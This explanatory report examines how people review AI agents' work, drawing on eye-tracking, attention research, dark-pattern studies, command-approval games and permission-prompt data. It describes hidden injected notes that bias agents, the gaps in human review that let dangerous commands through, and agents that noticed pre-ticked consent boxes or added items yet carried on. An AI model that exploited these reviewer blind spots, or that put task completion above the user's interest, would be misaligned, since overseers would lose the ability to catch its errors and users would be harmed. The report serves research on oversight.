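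People also avoid areas that look like advertising, even ones that contain what they need. Benway and Lane called this banner blindness in 1998, after their participants overlooked large, conspicuous banners that contained the information they were looking for. In a commentary on the work, the designer Don Norman advised putting important things first, at the top of the page. In a more recent eye-tracking session, a woman was looking for hikes in the Andes on a site that also mentioned them in its right-hand column. The column took up a quarter of the content area but received only one of her 132 fixations there, apparently because she took it for advertising.

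An agent working from the page's text doesn't have banner blindness, so it may use something in the right-hand column that the reviewer has ignored. The reviewer may also skip a warning to check a source if it is in a brightly coloured box that looks like an advert.

### Reading with a goal

A reader's goal changes what they read. *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025) cites several studies in which people moved their eyes differently when they skimmed or proofread than when they read to understand. In other studies, people with a particular question read the parts of a text relevant to it differently from the rest.

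A reviewer's goal can help them find important information or cause them to miss it. A reviewer who wants to know whether a hotel room is refundable will look for the word "refund", even far down the page, but one who only wants to confirm the price and dates may never notice that word.

Pernice (2025), in *Scanning Patterns on the Web Are Optimized for the Current Task*, warns that the wording of a task in a usability study can alert participants to features they might otherwise miss. This is a nuisance for researchers, but it could be useful in oversight, where a reviewer's instructions might be worded to draw attention to the right part of a page. It also means that a test in which participants know what to look for will make reviewers seem more observant than they normally are.

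### Search pages with AI summaries

Many people now see an AI summary before they see any of its sources. In *An Eye Tracking Study* (Allawati, McKay and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed ten search tasks, such as finding out how much the average American gives to charity. The researchers built copies of Google's results pages, each with an AI summary above ten ordinary results. Participants could open the results and take as long as they liked.

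Participants looked at the summaries for an average of 27.3 seconds and at the ordinary results for 14.8 seconds, although the results contained 2.8 times as many words. That is 170 milliseconds per word for the summaries and 34 for the results. Reading at 250 words a minute takes 240 milliseconds per word, so participants had time to read about 70% of the summaries and 14% of the results.

Participants still read in an F-pattern, but the summary now occupied the favoured position at the top. They spent four times as long on the part of the page visible without scrolling as on the rest, although it made up only 44% of the page. The first ordinary result received 9% of the viewing time, compared with 31% in an earlier study without summaries, though that study had different participants and a different page design.

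The researchers suspect that people looked at the summary because it interested them, not only because it was at the top. They point to older research in which adverts above the results got less attention than the first result. Their experiment cannot separate the two explanations because the summary was always at the top. They also removed the source links that Google includes in its summaries, so participants could not use them to check a claim.

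Trust does not explain the difference in viewing time well. Of the 33 participants who answered a question about trust, 15 found the ordinary results more trustworthy, 12 chose the summary, and 6 saw no difference or gave a mixed answer. Eight mentioned the need to check AI summaries. A reviewer might likewise read most of an agent's summary and only glance at the sources below, even if they don't particularly trust the summary.

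People do not always read Google's AI summaries thoroughly. Search Engine Land's *Most users only read a third of Google’s AI Overviews* reports on a usability study in which the median user scrolled through only 30% of the summary. On desktop computers, 7.4% of users clicked on one of its sources, compared with 19% on phones.

### Does this hold for a reviewer whose job is to check?

None of these studies followed people whose job was to check what an agent had read. Some of the findings should still apply to them, since a professional reviewer has the same narrow area of clear vision as everyone else and cannot take in a whole page at a glance. The figures for how much of a page people read are much less likely to apply, because they come from people who were browsing for their own purposes and could leave once they had what they wanted, while a reviewer may have a duty to read to the end.

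The reviewer may not have time to do that, however. A 1,000-word page takes four minutes to read at 250 words a minute. If an agent opens twenty of these pages to compare hotels, its reviewer needs 80 minutes to read them once. Few people would use an agent that saved them an hour of searching but required more than an hour of reading. In practice, the reviewer has to choose which pages or passages to read, or read all of them too fast. The participants who had 30 seconds per text got about two in five questions wrong, even though they knew the questions were coming.

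Knowing the subject helps readers remember more of a text. In an older experiment that Bai and colleagues used to test their model, readers who knew more about a topic recalled 45% of the points in a text, compared with 34% for those who knew less. A travel agent is therefore likely to remember more of a page of booking conditions than an occasional traveller who reads it for the same amount of time.

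Checking can also be monotonous, so reviewers' attention may lapse. *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading*, which combines data from several studies, found that people skip more words when their minds wander, and that their skipping depends less on how long or common the words are. The increase is largest for less common words, such as those in a product name or an unusual condition, which often distinguish one page from another.

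People's own accounts of how they read are also unreliable. Dejan's *Most People Don't Read* reports that a search-marketing company tracked 269 visitors to one of its articles in December 2025 and asked them whether they were readers or skimmers. Only half of those who called themselves readers stayed for more than 30 seconds and scrolled through more than three-quarters of the page. The sample was small and came from one company's site, and scrolling is a crude measure of reading. Still, a reviewer who ticks a box marked "I have read the sources" may sincerely believe it after reading only part of them.

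Reviewers may differ most from ordinary visitors in what they look for. A visitor usually has a question and can stop reading once they find the answer. A reviewer has to notice anything that should have changed the agent's decision, and often can't know in advance what to look for. It could be last year's date on a timetable or an instruction to the agent in the middle of a product review. Most pages will contain nothing like this, and people tend to overlook things they rarely find.

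## How does a model's use of a page differ from human attention?

A language model applies the same kind of calculation to a sentence at the bottom of a page as to the headline, because it doesn't read by moving eyes across the page. The model may still not use that sentence, but for different reasons than a reviewer would overlook it.

### How a transformer processes text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that repeatedly mix information from some tokens into others. For each token, the model calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one token's query by another token's key to get a score for how well they match. The higher the score, the more of the second token's value it adds to the first token. For a whole text, the formula is:

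**Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V**

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and QKᵀ is a table of scores, one for each pair of a query and a key. Dividing by the square root of d, the number of entries in a key, stops the scores from getting too large. For each query, softmax raises the number e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives attention weights that add up to 1. The model then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results.

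Suppose a hotel's page contains the words "Rooms not refundable", and each word is one token. The table shows how the model might update "refundable". The numbers are invented, and each value is a single number instead of a long list.

| Token | Score | e to the power of the score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| not | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | −2 | −1.33 |
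| refundable | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 |

The total, −1.12, becomes part of the model's representation of "refundable", which now reflects the "not" in front of it.

A model calculates many sets of attention weights for each token. LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, has 16 layers with 32 attention heads each, so it calculates 512 sets per token. In models that generate text, a token usually draws only on itself and the tokens before it. Some newer designs narrow this further, such as the one in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), which uses a selector to choose which earlier parts of the text a token draws on.

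### Why a high attention weight does not show a cause

Software can display attention weights as a heat map over a page, but a reviewer can't safely assume that the agent relied on the darkest words. For example, if the value of "not" in the example above were 0, the word would still have two-thirds of the weight but would add nothing to the total.

According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token of the input often gets the highest weight in 98% of a model's attention heads, even when it only marks the start of the text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the weights must add up to 1, so the model has to put weight somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant. During training, it learns to put that weight on the first token because that token is always there. The first token may still have some use, since *BOS Summary* (2026)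 cites an analysis which found that it carries information about the input as a whole.

Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether attention weights explain a model's output. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) shuffled the weights in trained text classifiers. It also searched for very different weights that left the output nearly unchanged, and often found them. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) replied that this did not rule out every use of the weights as an explanation. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that most of this early debate concerned simple classifiers with a single attention mechanism. The debate therefore doesn't settle the question for language models.

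In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a bonus to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks inside language models, which raised the attention these tokens received by 16% to 24%. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B. They seemed to get worse in a larger LLaMA model, and the effects in a fourth model roughly cancelled out. But when the researchers inserted commas between clauses in the text itself, predictions degraded less over distances of 40 to 80 tokens. All four models were small, and the researchers confirmed the rise in attention only between tokens close together.

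### Testing what happens when text is removed

A more direct way to find out whether a sentence mattered is to remove it and run the model again. For a yes-or-no question, the effect is the change in the log-odds of "yes":

**effect = ln(P(yes) / P(no)) with the sentence − ln(P(yes) / P(no)) without it**

Suppose an agent has to decide whether a guest can get a refund. When the page includes the sentence "This rate is non-refundable", the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.1, or log-odds of −2.20. Without the sentence, the probability is 0.6, or log-odds of 0.41. The sentence changes the log-odds by −2.61, a strong push towards "no".

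*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared models' attention weights with the effects of removing sentences, using 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. One open model's attention weights typically accounted for about 90% of the variation in another's. But they accounted for at most about 6% of the variation in how much removing a sentence changed another model's answer, and usually for less than 1%.

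This comparison used one model's weights and another model's removal effects, so differences between the models could explain some of the poor match. They can't explain all of it, because one open model's removal effects typically accounted for about 40% of the variation in another's.

The same experiments suggest how a reviewer might investigate a commercial model whose inner workings are secret. Chlenski and colleagues used an open model, Qwen 2.5-14B, to guess which sentence had most influenced GPT-4o. When one sentence strongly supported the answer, Qwen guessed correctly 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance. On the other questions, it was right only 47% of the time. The method works best on pages where a person could probably have found the most influential sentence without it.

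Removal tests can miss text that the model used. If a page states its refund policy twice, removing either statement may not change the model's answer. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) checked several highlighting methods on cases where they knew which text the model had used. For example, one passage placed the headquarters of a Welsh football club in Ankara, and another in Calgary. If the model answered "Ankara", it must have used the first passage, so a good method should highlight that passage.

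Attention weights did poorly in most of these tests, as did a common gradient-based method, which estimates how sensitive the output is to small changes in each token. The best method used the weights of particular attention heads that control how a model uses supplied text. Attention weights can therefore be informative if researchers first identify which heads matter. All the methods, including removal, became less accurate as the text got longer, and with two passages each method tended to be biased towards either the earlier or the later one. Web pages are usually much longer than these passages.

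Agents pose a further problem because they read their own notes. An agent might write "free cancellation" after opening a hotel's page, then rely on that note when it makes the booking ten steps later. A test that looks only for a direct link between the page and the booking can miss the page's influence. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) trace influence through the text the model generates along the way, which made explanations up to 40% more faithful on average.

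### Text that never reaches the model or does not help it

*FocusAgent* (2025) describes a system that trims each page to the lines that seem relevant to the task, which can remove information the agent needs. On a task that involved reading values from charts, an agent with the full page solved all four test cases in a single step. With the trimmed page, an agent using a Claude model spent all 15 permitted steps going to the wrong pages and never found the answer. In other tasks, trimming removed the cues that would have shown the agent that its last action had changed nothing.

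Showing an agent more of the page can help stronger models and hurt weaker ones. In *Read More, Think More*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) gave agents 330 office tasks, such as ordering items and filtering lists, and showed them pages as either accessibility trees or HTML. The HTML averaged about 57,000 tokens per step, compared with 7,000 for the tree. With HTML, GPT-5.1's success rate rose from 56% to 73%, while that of gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model, fell from 46% to 28%. The stronger models apparently used layout details in the code, such as which element lay on top of another. The weaker model more often tried to click on elements that did not exist.

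Many web agents also process the full page again at every step, whether or not it has changed, according to *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026). A person who has already read a form usually looks only at the part that changes.

### Does position in a long input still matter?

A model may also use a fact less reliably because of where the fact appears in the input. In 2023, researchers described a "lost in the middle" effect, in which GPT-3.5's accuracy could fall by more than 20 percentage points when the relevant document was in the middle of its input instead of at the beginning or end.

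The effect of position is now much smaller in this kind of test. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document to five different positions. GPT-5.2's accuracy in English differed by only 2.1 points between its best and worst positions, compared with 6.8 points for the small model Qwen3-1.7B. The gap nearly disappeared in DeepSeek models that reasoned at length before answering. Position mattered somewhat more in other languages, with a gap of 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic, for example.

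Similar-looking text can still sharply reduce a model's accuracy. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a school maths problem at the end or in the middle of an input of up to 64,000 tokens. When other unanswered maths problems surrounded it, all four of the newer models they tested scored 16 to 56 percentage points lower with the problem in the middle than at the end. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved every problem at the end of an 8,000-token input but only 68% of those in the middle. Adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought every model's accuracy at this length back to within 4 points of normal. Each condition had only 50 problems, so the individual figures are rough.

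These results don't necessarily conflict. Li and colleagues moved a fact and always put the question last, whereas Zhang and colleagues moved the task and placed it among similar ones. In the five older models that Zhang and colleagues tested, 76% of the wrong answers given when the task was in the middle matched the answer to a surrounding problem. Confusion between similar items therefore seems to be a bigger problem for current models than position alone. An agent reading a table of forty nearly identical room rates might apply one room's cancellation terms to another, although neither experiment tested this.

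Some researchers expect models to keep using the middle of a long input poorly. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues mathematically that the transformer's structure causes this weakness before any training, and that it gets worse over the first 100 training steps. That is little evidence about models that have finished training, and Li and colleagues found only a small effect in the large ones. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) notes that the effect varies with the model, the task and the length of the input, and that it was marginal in one realistic document-search setting. Engineers also shouldn't simply delete the middle of a long input. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out that models still make some use of text that is hard for them to use, and that the answer may be in the part removed.

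### How agents used a page full of advertising

*Machine-Readable Ads* (Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl, 2025) tested what agents notice on a copy of an Austrian newspaper's website. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash worked mainly from the DOM, while OpenAI's Operator worked from screenshots. The tasks included subscribing, finding discount codes and summarising sports news.

Banners at the sides of the page advertised the subscription. When the words "Order Now" were part of the banner's picture, no agent clicked on it in ten runs per model. When the researchers laid a real button over the picture, the three DOM-based models clicked on it in five to seven runs out of ten. An off-screen text label, which no person would see, drew clicks in nine or ten runs out of ten.

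A person would have seen the same banner in all three versions, so if an agent followed the off-screen label, a reviewer could not tell from the page why it had clicked there. Operator never clicked on the banners in these tests, although it could presumably see them. The "Subscribe" link it used at the top of the page was enough for the task, so the lack of clicks doesn't show that it failed to notice the banners.

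The agents also stopped early. None of them retrieved a special offer one screen down when an ordinary subscription offer was already visible. When asked explicitly for discount codes, Claude found the offer in eight runs out of ten, but Gemini found it once and GPT-4o never did. When the researchers put a coupon on the tenth page of an endless feed, no agent reached it. According to the paper's summary, agents never went further than two screens, though its logs record up to five scroll actions in a run.

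An agent that stops scrolling may also wrongly conclude that something it can't currently see is unavailable. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) describes a safeguard against this mistake that records whether a page can scroll further.

Moving content caused other failures. Claude found a coupon on the third slide of a rotating advert, but only because it worked slowly enough to still be on the page when that slide appeared. Operator used the advert's controls to find the same coupon every time.

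The task could lead an agent to give too much weight to a piece of text. The site offered people who bought a subscription a chance to win a holiday. When asked to find and enter competitions, GPT-4o and Claude paid for a subscription in all ten runs, and Gemini did so in seven. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may scroll further or treat pictures and payments differently.

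Position on the page also affected agents' choices in Allouah, Besbes and colleagues' *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025). Agents chose among eight products in two rows of four, and the researchers shuffled the positions. If two products in the same column were otherwise identical, Claude Sonnet 4 was about 3.4 times as likely to choose the upper one, compared with 2.8 times for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 times for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models also differed in which columns they preferred.

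Position influenced which product the agents chose, even though all eight were in their input. The agents still had strong preferences for certain positions when they received the products as a plain list of data without pictures, and telling them to ignore position did little to help. This suggests that their bias differs from people's tendency to favour the top of a page, though the two may look similar.

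### Do attention weights resemble eye movements?

Some researchers compare attention weights with eye movements directly. In Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues' *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), 24 people read pairs of chatbot answers and chose the better one while an eye tracker recorded how long they looked at each word. The researchers then calculated how much attention various language models gave each word, and how closely the ranking of words by attention matched the ranking by viewing time.

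How closely the models matched people's reading depended heavily on the layer. BERT, an older type of model in which each word can draw on the words both before and after it, matched most closely in its first layer. Text-generating models such as Llama and Mistral usually matched weakly in the early layers and most closely in the middle and upper ones. BERT was the closer match overall, perhaps because readers can also look back and revise their understanding of an earlier word.

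Some models matched people better when they received the user's question together with the answer, as the human readers had. Extra training to follow instructions or predict human preferences did not reliably improve the match, and newer versions of Llama matched people less well than older ones.

Studies also differ in which model layer and which human measure they compare. Some use the first layer and others the last, while Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used whichever layer matched best, which makes the agreement look stronger. Among the human measures, total reading time gave a closer match than the length of the first fixation. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026) instead compares attention from a word to earlier words with readers' backward eye movements. *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code* (2026) trains a model's attention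 to match the time programmers spend looking at each word, starting from the deeper layers because earlier work had found them closest to human gaze.

Word length may explain some of the agreement. People look at long words for longer, and long words often consist of several tokens whose attention the researchers add together. Even a close match would not show that people and models rely on the same words, because a high attention weight does not show that a word affected the model's output.

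A long look also does not mean that a person considers a word important. In the same study, people spent more time per word on the answers they rejected than on those they preferred, and may have been puzzling over unclear phrases. Models also disagree with each other about what is important. In the experiments by Chlenski and colleagues, pairs of models agreed more closely on the answer than on which sentences led to it, although this difference mostly disappeared among questions with the same correct answer.

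### Why larger models can be worse at predicting reading times

A language model's surprisal, its measure of how unexpected a word is, helps predict how long people look at that word. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) recounts that early studies found better models made better predictions. But in 2022, researchers found that the larger a GPT-2 model was, the worse its surprisal fitted human reading times. Later studies confirmed this with a wider range of models.

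Rare words are one likely reason that larger models predict human reading times less accurately. A large model has learned from so much text that it can predict words that still surprise people. Suppose a hotel's page mentions an unusual local tax. A small model might give the tax's name a probability of 1/4,096, or 12 bits of surprisal, and a large one 1/16, or 4 bits. If readers slow down as much as they usually do for a 12-bit word, a reading time estimated from the large model's surprisal will be too short. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) describes evidence for this explanation.

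Larger models also predict too little reading time for names and too much for small grammatical words, according to work cited in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading* (2026). A third explanation is that reading times mostly reflect simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the previous word. Large models learn far more complicated patterns, so their predictions move away from these statistics.

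*Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) found that giving models a memory limitation similar to people's made their predictions of reading time worse, so limited memory, another seemingly obvious explanation, may not account for the poor fit. The poor fit also doesn't prove that large models process language in an entirely different way from people, and *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) argues that the two are similar internally.

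A more capable agent is not necessarily a better guide to what its reviewer will find surprising. It may treat an unusual name or condition as routine when a person would stop to look at it.

### Can models predict where people look?

*UIGaze* (Song, Lee and Seo, 2026) tested nine models in April 2026 on predicting where people would look in 1,980 images of web pages, desktop programs, phone apps and posters. The images came from UEyes, a dataset of eye-tracking records from 62 people. Each model had to list 30 to 50 points where people would look and rate how strongly each would attract them. The researchers blurred these points into a saliency map, which shows how likely people are to look at each part of an image, and compared it with a map of where people had looked.

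The match between the two maps is given as a correlation, where 1 means they have the same pattern and 0 means they are unrelated. The table shows four of the nine models.

| Model | First second of viewing | First 3 seconds | Full 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.217 | 0.326 | 0.408 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.227 | 0.303 | 0.344 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.059 | 0.103 | 0.144 |
| UI-TARS 1.5 | 0.078 | 0.101 | 0.086 |

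Of the nine models, GPT-5.4 best matched where people looked over seven seconds, but its correlation of 0.408 leaves most of the variation in their gaze unexplained. Nearly all the models did better over seven seconds than over one. Song and colleagues think this is because the models pick out meaningful parts of the screen, which people reach after exploring it, whereas the first glance depends more on what stands out visually. GPT-5.4 did best on desktop programs, with a correlation of 0.506, compared with 0.371 on web pages.

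ByteDance built UI-TARS 1.5 to operate interfaces, yet it came last. On phone apps, its predictions had no relation to where people looked. A model can evidently learn which button to press without learning what attracts people's attention, although UI-TARS may also have done poorly because the question was so unlike its training tasks.

The experiment tested whether models can predict where people look on a screen, not which parts of it the models use themselves. GPT-5.4 could correctly predict that people will ignore a grey line of small print and still base its own decision on that line. A model that predicts gaze badly might still use the same information as a person. To find out what an agent relied on, researchers would have to remove or change parts of the screen and see whether its action changed.

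## What happens when people supervise agents whose reading differs from theirs?

A person who supervises an agent has to follow both the page and what the agent does with it. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, September 2025) compares agents working alone, people working alone, and people supervising an agent on the same pages. The pages contained dark patterns, which are designs that push visitors into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked consent box.

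### How agents and people fell for manipulative designs

The researchers built 16 websites in the style of well-known shops, social networks and video services. Each site had one dark pattern and an ordinary task, such as buying a product or subscribing to a creator. Six agents tried the tasks first. Four were general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) that controlled a browser through the Browser Use software. The other two, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, were products designed to operate computers.

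All six agents avoided the designs that rely on social or emotional pressure, such as false deadlines and claims that a product is nearly sold out, but rarely because they had recognised the manipulation. No agent mentioned a manipulative design in its stated reasoning on more than six of the 16 sites. GPT-4o, for example, avoided an emotional appeal only because it chose the first reasonably priced item.

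Agents sometimes noticed a problem but did nothing about it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 noted that a box for sharing the user's information was already ticked, but neither unticked it. When another site slipped an extra item into the basket, Claude noted the duplicate but went on to checkout. The researchers conclude that the agents prioritized completing the task over protecting the user, especially when protection took extra steps. Operator and Claude Computer Use were more cautious because their makers had set them to ask the user before certain sensitive steps.

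The researchers then recruited 22 people. Each did eight tasks alone and eight while supervising Operator, which had performed best. Participants did not know that the study was about manipulation. To supervise, they watched a recording of Operator at work, which they could pause, let play to show approval, or skip to show objection.

People who worked alone had trouble with many of the same designs as the agents, but for different reasons. Five said they had scanned for anything that stood out, and so missed information the site had disguised. Others created an account they didn't need because they were used to sites requiring one. But people were better at correcting plainly wrong results. When the extra item appeared in the basket, 70% noticed and removed it, while none of the four general-purpose models did.

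### Did the reviewers help, or did the agent?

On average, participants avoided 72% of the manipulations when working alone and 85% when supervising Operator. Their results with Operator were better on ten of the 16 designs, the same on four and worse on two. The paper's text reports improvements on 14 designs, but that includes the four ties. The table shows both designs with worse results and some of those with better results.

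| Design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising | What Operator did in the earlier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra item added to the basket | 70% | 100% | Avoided it |
| Consent box already ticked | 33% | 80% | Paused to ask |
| Confusingly worded consent question | 45% | 82% | Paused to ask |
| Relevant information disguised | 20% | 33% | Paused to ask |
| Optional account presented as required | 40% | 25% | Paused to ask |
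| Misleading claims about what others chose | 100% | 91% | Avoided it |

Operator probably accounted for some of the improvement. In the earlier test, it had avoided 11 of the designs without help. If it did the same in the recordings, a participant could avoid those designs just by letting the video play. Participants supervising Operator avoided 98% of these 11 designs on average, compared with 90% for people working alone.

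Operator had paused to ask the user on the other five designs, so they are a better test of the reviewer. On these, participants avoided 54% of the manipulations when supervising and 33% when alone. The pause may have helped by alerting them to a decision. According to the researchers, participants nearly always examined an action when Operator explicitly asked them to confirm it. They still let almost half of these manipulations through.

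The figures for single designs are rough because only 10 to 12 people tried each one in each condition. For example, the fall from 40% to 25% for the optional account was from 4 people out of 10 to 3 out of 12. The gain on the ticked box, from 4 out of 12 to 8 out of 10, is harder to attribute to chance.

Supervising participants also tended to stop the task when Operator did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This protected them from manipulations they had not identified. The formula for a catch excludes these cases.

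### Attentional tunnelling

Attentional tunnelling means focusing on one part of a display and missing the rest. After each task, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any manipulation. Participants said no after 66% of supervised tasks and 59% of tasks they did alone. Four participants said they had looked only at the item Operator selected and overlooked manipulative claims about other products. Two others inspected only the tab Operator had opened. One accepted Operator's choice of bin bags, then returned to the site and decided the bags might be too small.

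The percentages are weak evidence on their own. With 22 people doing eight tasks in each condition, a gap of seven points is about 12 answers out of 176, which could easily be chance. Supervising participants may also have had less to notice, because they saw only a recording of the agent's screen and could not scroll further down or open another tab. Some of the gap may therefore reflect missing information rather than less attention.

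Participants' accounts of their own behaviour support tunnelling better, although they gave these accounts in interviews after each task and nobody tracked their eyes. Tunnelling also fits the research on anchoring that Mitchell and colleagues cite, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

The display also made supervision harder. It showed Operator's plan as text in one panel and its actions in another. Eight participants described switching between the panels, and they often missed actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess why Operator made a choice, and one assumed that it had picked the cheapest product. Researchers are trying to improve such displays, and *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) focuses on how people find and define an agent's errors.

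Operator works from screenshots, so it receives roughly the same page as its supervisor. The experiment did not test how people supervise an agent that works from the DOM.

### When someone has tampered with the agent

People do much worse when they can't see the cause of the problem. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks to complete with agents that the researchers had secretly manipulated. Five of the nine scenarios tampered with what the agent read, three with its memory and one with its tools. In one scenario, the participant was a manager choosing a job candidate, and a hidden note in a CV biased the agent's recommendation.

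Only 8.6% of participants noticed that anything was wrong, and 2.7% identified the attack. Yet 75.3% said they were confident they could spot risks from AI. Technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios, apparently because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to the content.

The participants in the hiring task could have read the CVs themselves. Reading them would not have revealed a hidden note, but it might have shown that the recommended candidate was a poor fit. A reviewer in this position has to check the agent's conclusion against the visible evidence, which means doing part of the work they had delegated.

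### The approval game

Many coding agents ask their users the narrower question of whether to allow a particular command. In 2026, Alex Wauters published a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. Some commands are routine, while others would delete files or send passwords to an outside server. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 rounds of the game.

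The average player missed about a third of the threats. Players caught every threat in 35.2% of cases, but some did it by blocking nearly everything. Only 20.8% caught them all while blocking at most one in five safe commands, and 7% approved every command.

How often players missed a threat depended on how dangerous it looked:

| Type of command | Threats missed |
|---|---|
| Obviously destructive, such as deleting the whole disk | 11.7% |
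| Making a lasting change to the system | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running unknown code | 33.4% |
| Going beyond the task, such as opening a file of cloud passwords | 35.0% |

Players most often missed "npm run analyze", which they approved 64.7% of the time. This command runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze", and in this case the script sent data to an outside address. The command looks like a request to run a standard tool that analyses a program's files, but the script's text was in the agent's log, just above the approval prompt. The game had three commands of this kind, and players missed them 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to send out data or run harmful code.

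The revealing content was on the screen, but players may have failed because they did not look at the log or because they read the script without understanding it. The game recorded only their decisions, so its data cannot show which happened.

The overall miss rate is weak evidence of how often developers miss threats at work. Players chose to take part, many probably after seeing a discussion of the game on the technology forum Hacker News. They had a time limit and nothing real to lose, which should have made them less careful than a developer protecting their own files. But the game warned them about threats, and about 34% of the commands were threats, so they had more reason to be suspicious than developers normally do. Comparisons between commands are more reliable, because players saw all of them under similar conditions.

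Players also blocked many harmless commands. They refused 45% of requests to delete old build files, a routine task for developers, and 59% of requests to download packages from an internal server. Players who block more readily will catch more threats but also stop more useful work.

### Approval prompts in real use

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Users reject plans much more often, 39% of the time.

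If 99% of commands are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of them, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. And a user who rejects a plan may just prefer a different approach. The evidence that people avoid permission prompts is clearer. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. At OpenAI, a sizable minority of internal users allow every command that begins with "python", which can run almost any program.

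To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked it. Auto mode, in which a classifier decides in the user's place, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked the command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts.

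These testers did far worse than the players of the approval game, who caught about two-thirds of the threats. The comparison is loose because the commands and the people were different, but expectation probably explains much of the gap. The players were looking for threats, while the testers faced one dangerous command among routine ones and did not know that the study was about what they approved.

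In that respect the testers' situation was closer to normal work, but it was less realistic in that they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default. Fatigue could explain the decline over a session, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have clicked faster from the start.

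The dangerous commands in this study were recognisable from their own text. A permission prompt helps less when the danger lies in what the agent has read. If a web page has led an agent to install the wrong package, the prompt may show an ordinary installation command. Claude Code uses software to handle part of this problem. Anthropic describes an automatic check that scans web pages and files for injected instructions before the agent receives them. The auto mode classifier then evaluates the agent's actions without seeing those pages or files, so text in them cannot influence its decision.

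Fewer approvals do not necessarily mean less supervision. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes another Anthropic study, in which experienced users let the agent run longer without approving each step but interrupted it more often. They seem to have moved from checking everything to stepping in when something looked unusual, which works only if the problem is visible in what the agent does.

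### What developers read and what they skip

Most of the 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed never looked at an agent's reasoning while it worked. The few who did glanced at it to see whether the agent's actions seemed to match. The researchers suspect this was because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. The reasoning was not a reliable guide anyway. One developer said it was wrong about 10% of the time but still sounded very confident.

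After the agent finished, they typically read:

- a comparison of the old and new code, often starting with the most important files
- test results, which are quicker to check than the code itself
- the agent's summary of its changes
- the names and inputs of new functions, to see whether each was needed

Several people treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Others asked the agent to draw a diagram of how data moved through the program, and checked the diagram. One person gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, although two agents can easily make the same mistake if they read the same misleading source.

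The developers gave practical reasons for these shortcuts. Agents produce a lot of code, and people find it harder to read code they did not write. When an agent corrects one mistake, it may change other parts, so the developer has to review everything again. Some developers also lacked the knowledge to judge the result. One had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month before, after reviewing lines that "looked legit".

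How much developers read depended on what was at stake. One developer on a large existing system read and approved every line because colleagues relied on that person to know how the code worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demo prototype.

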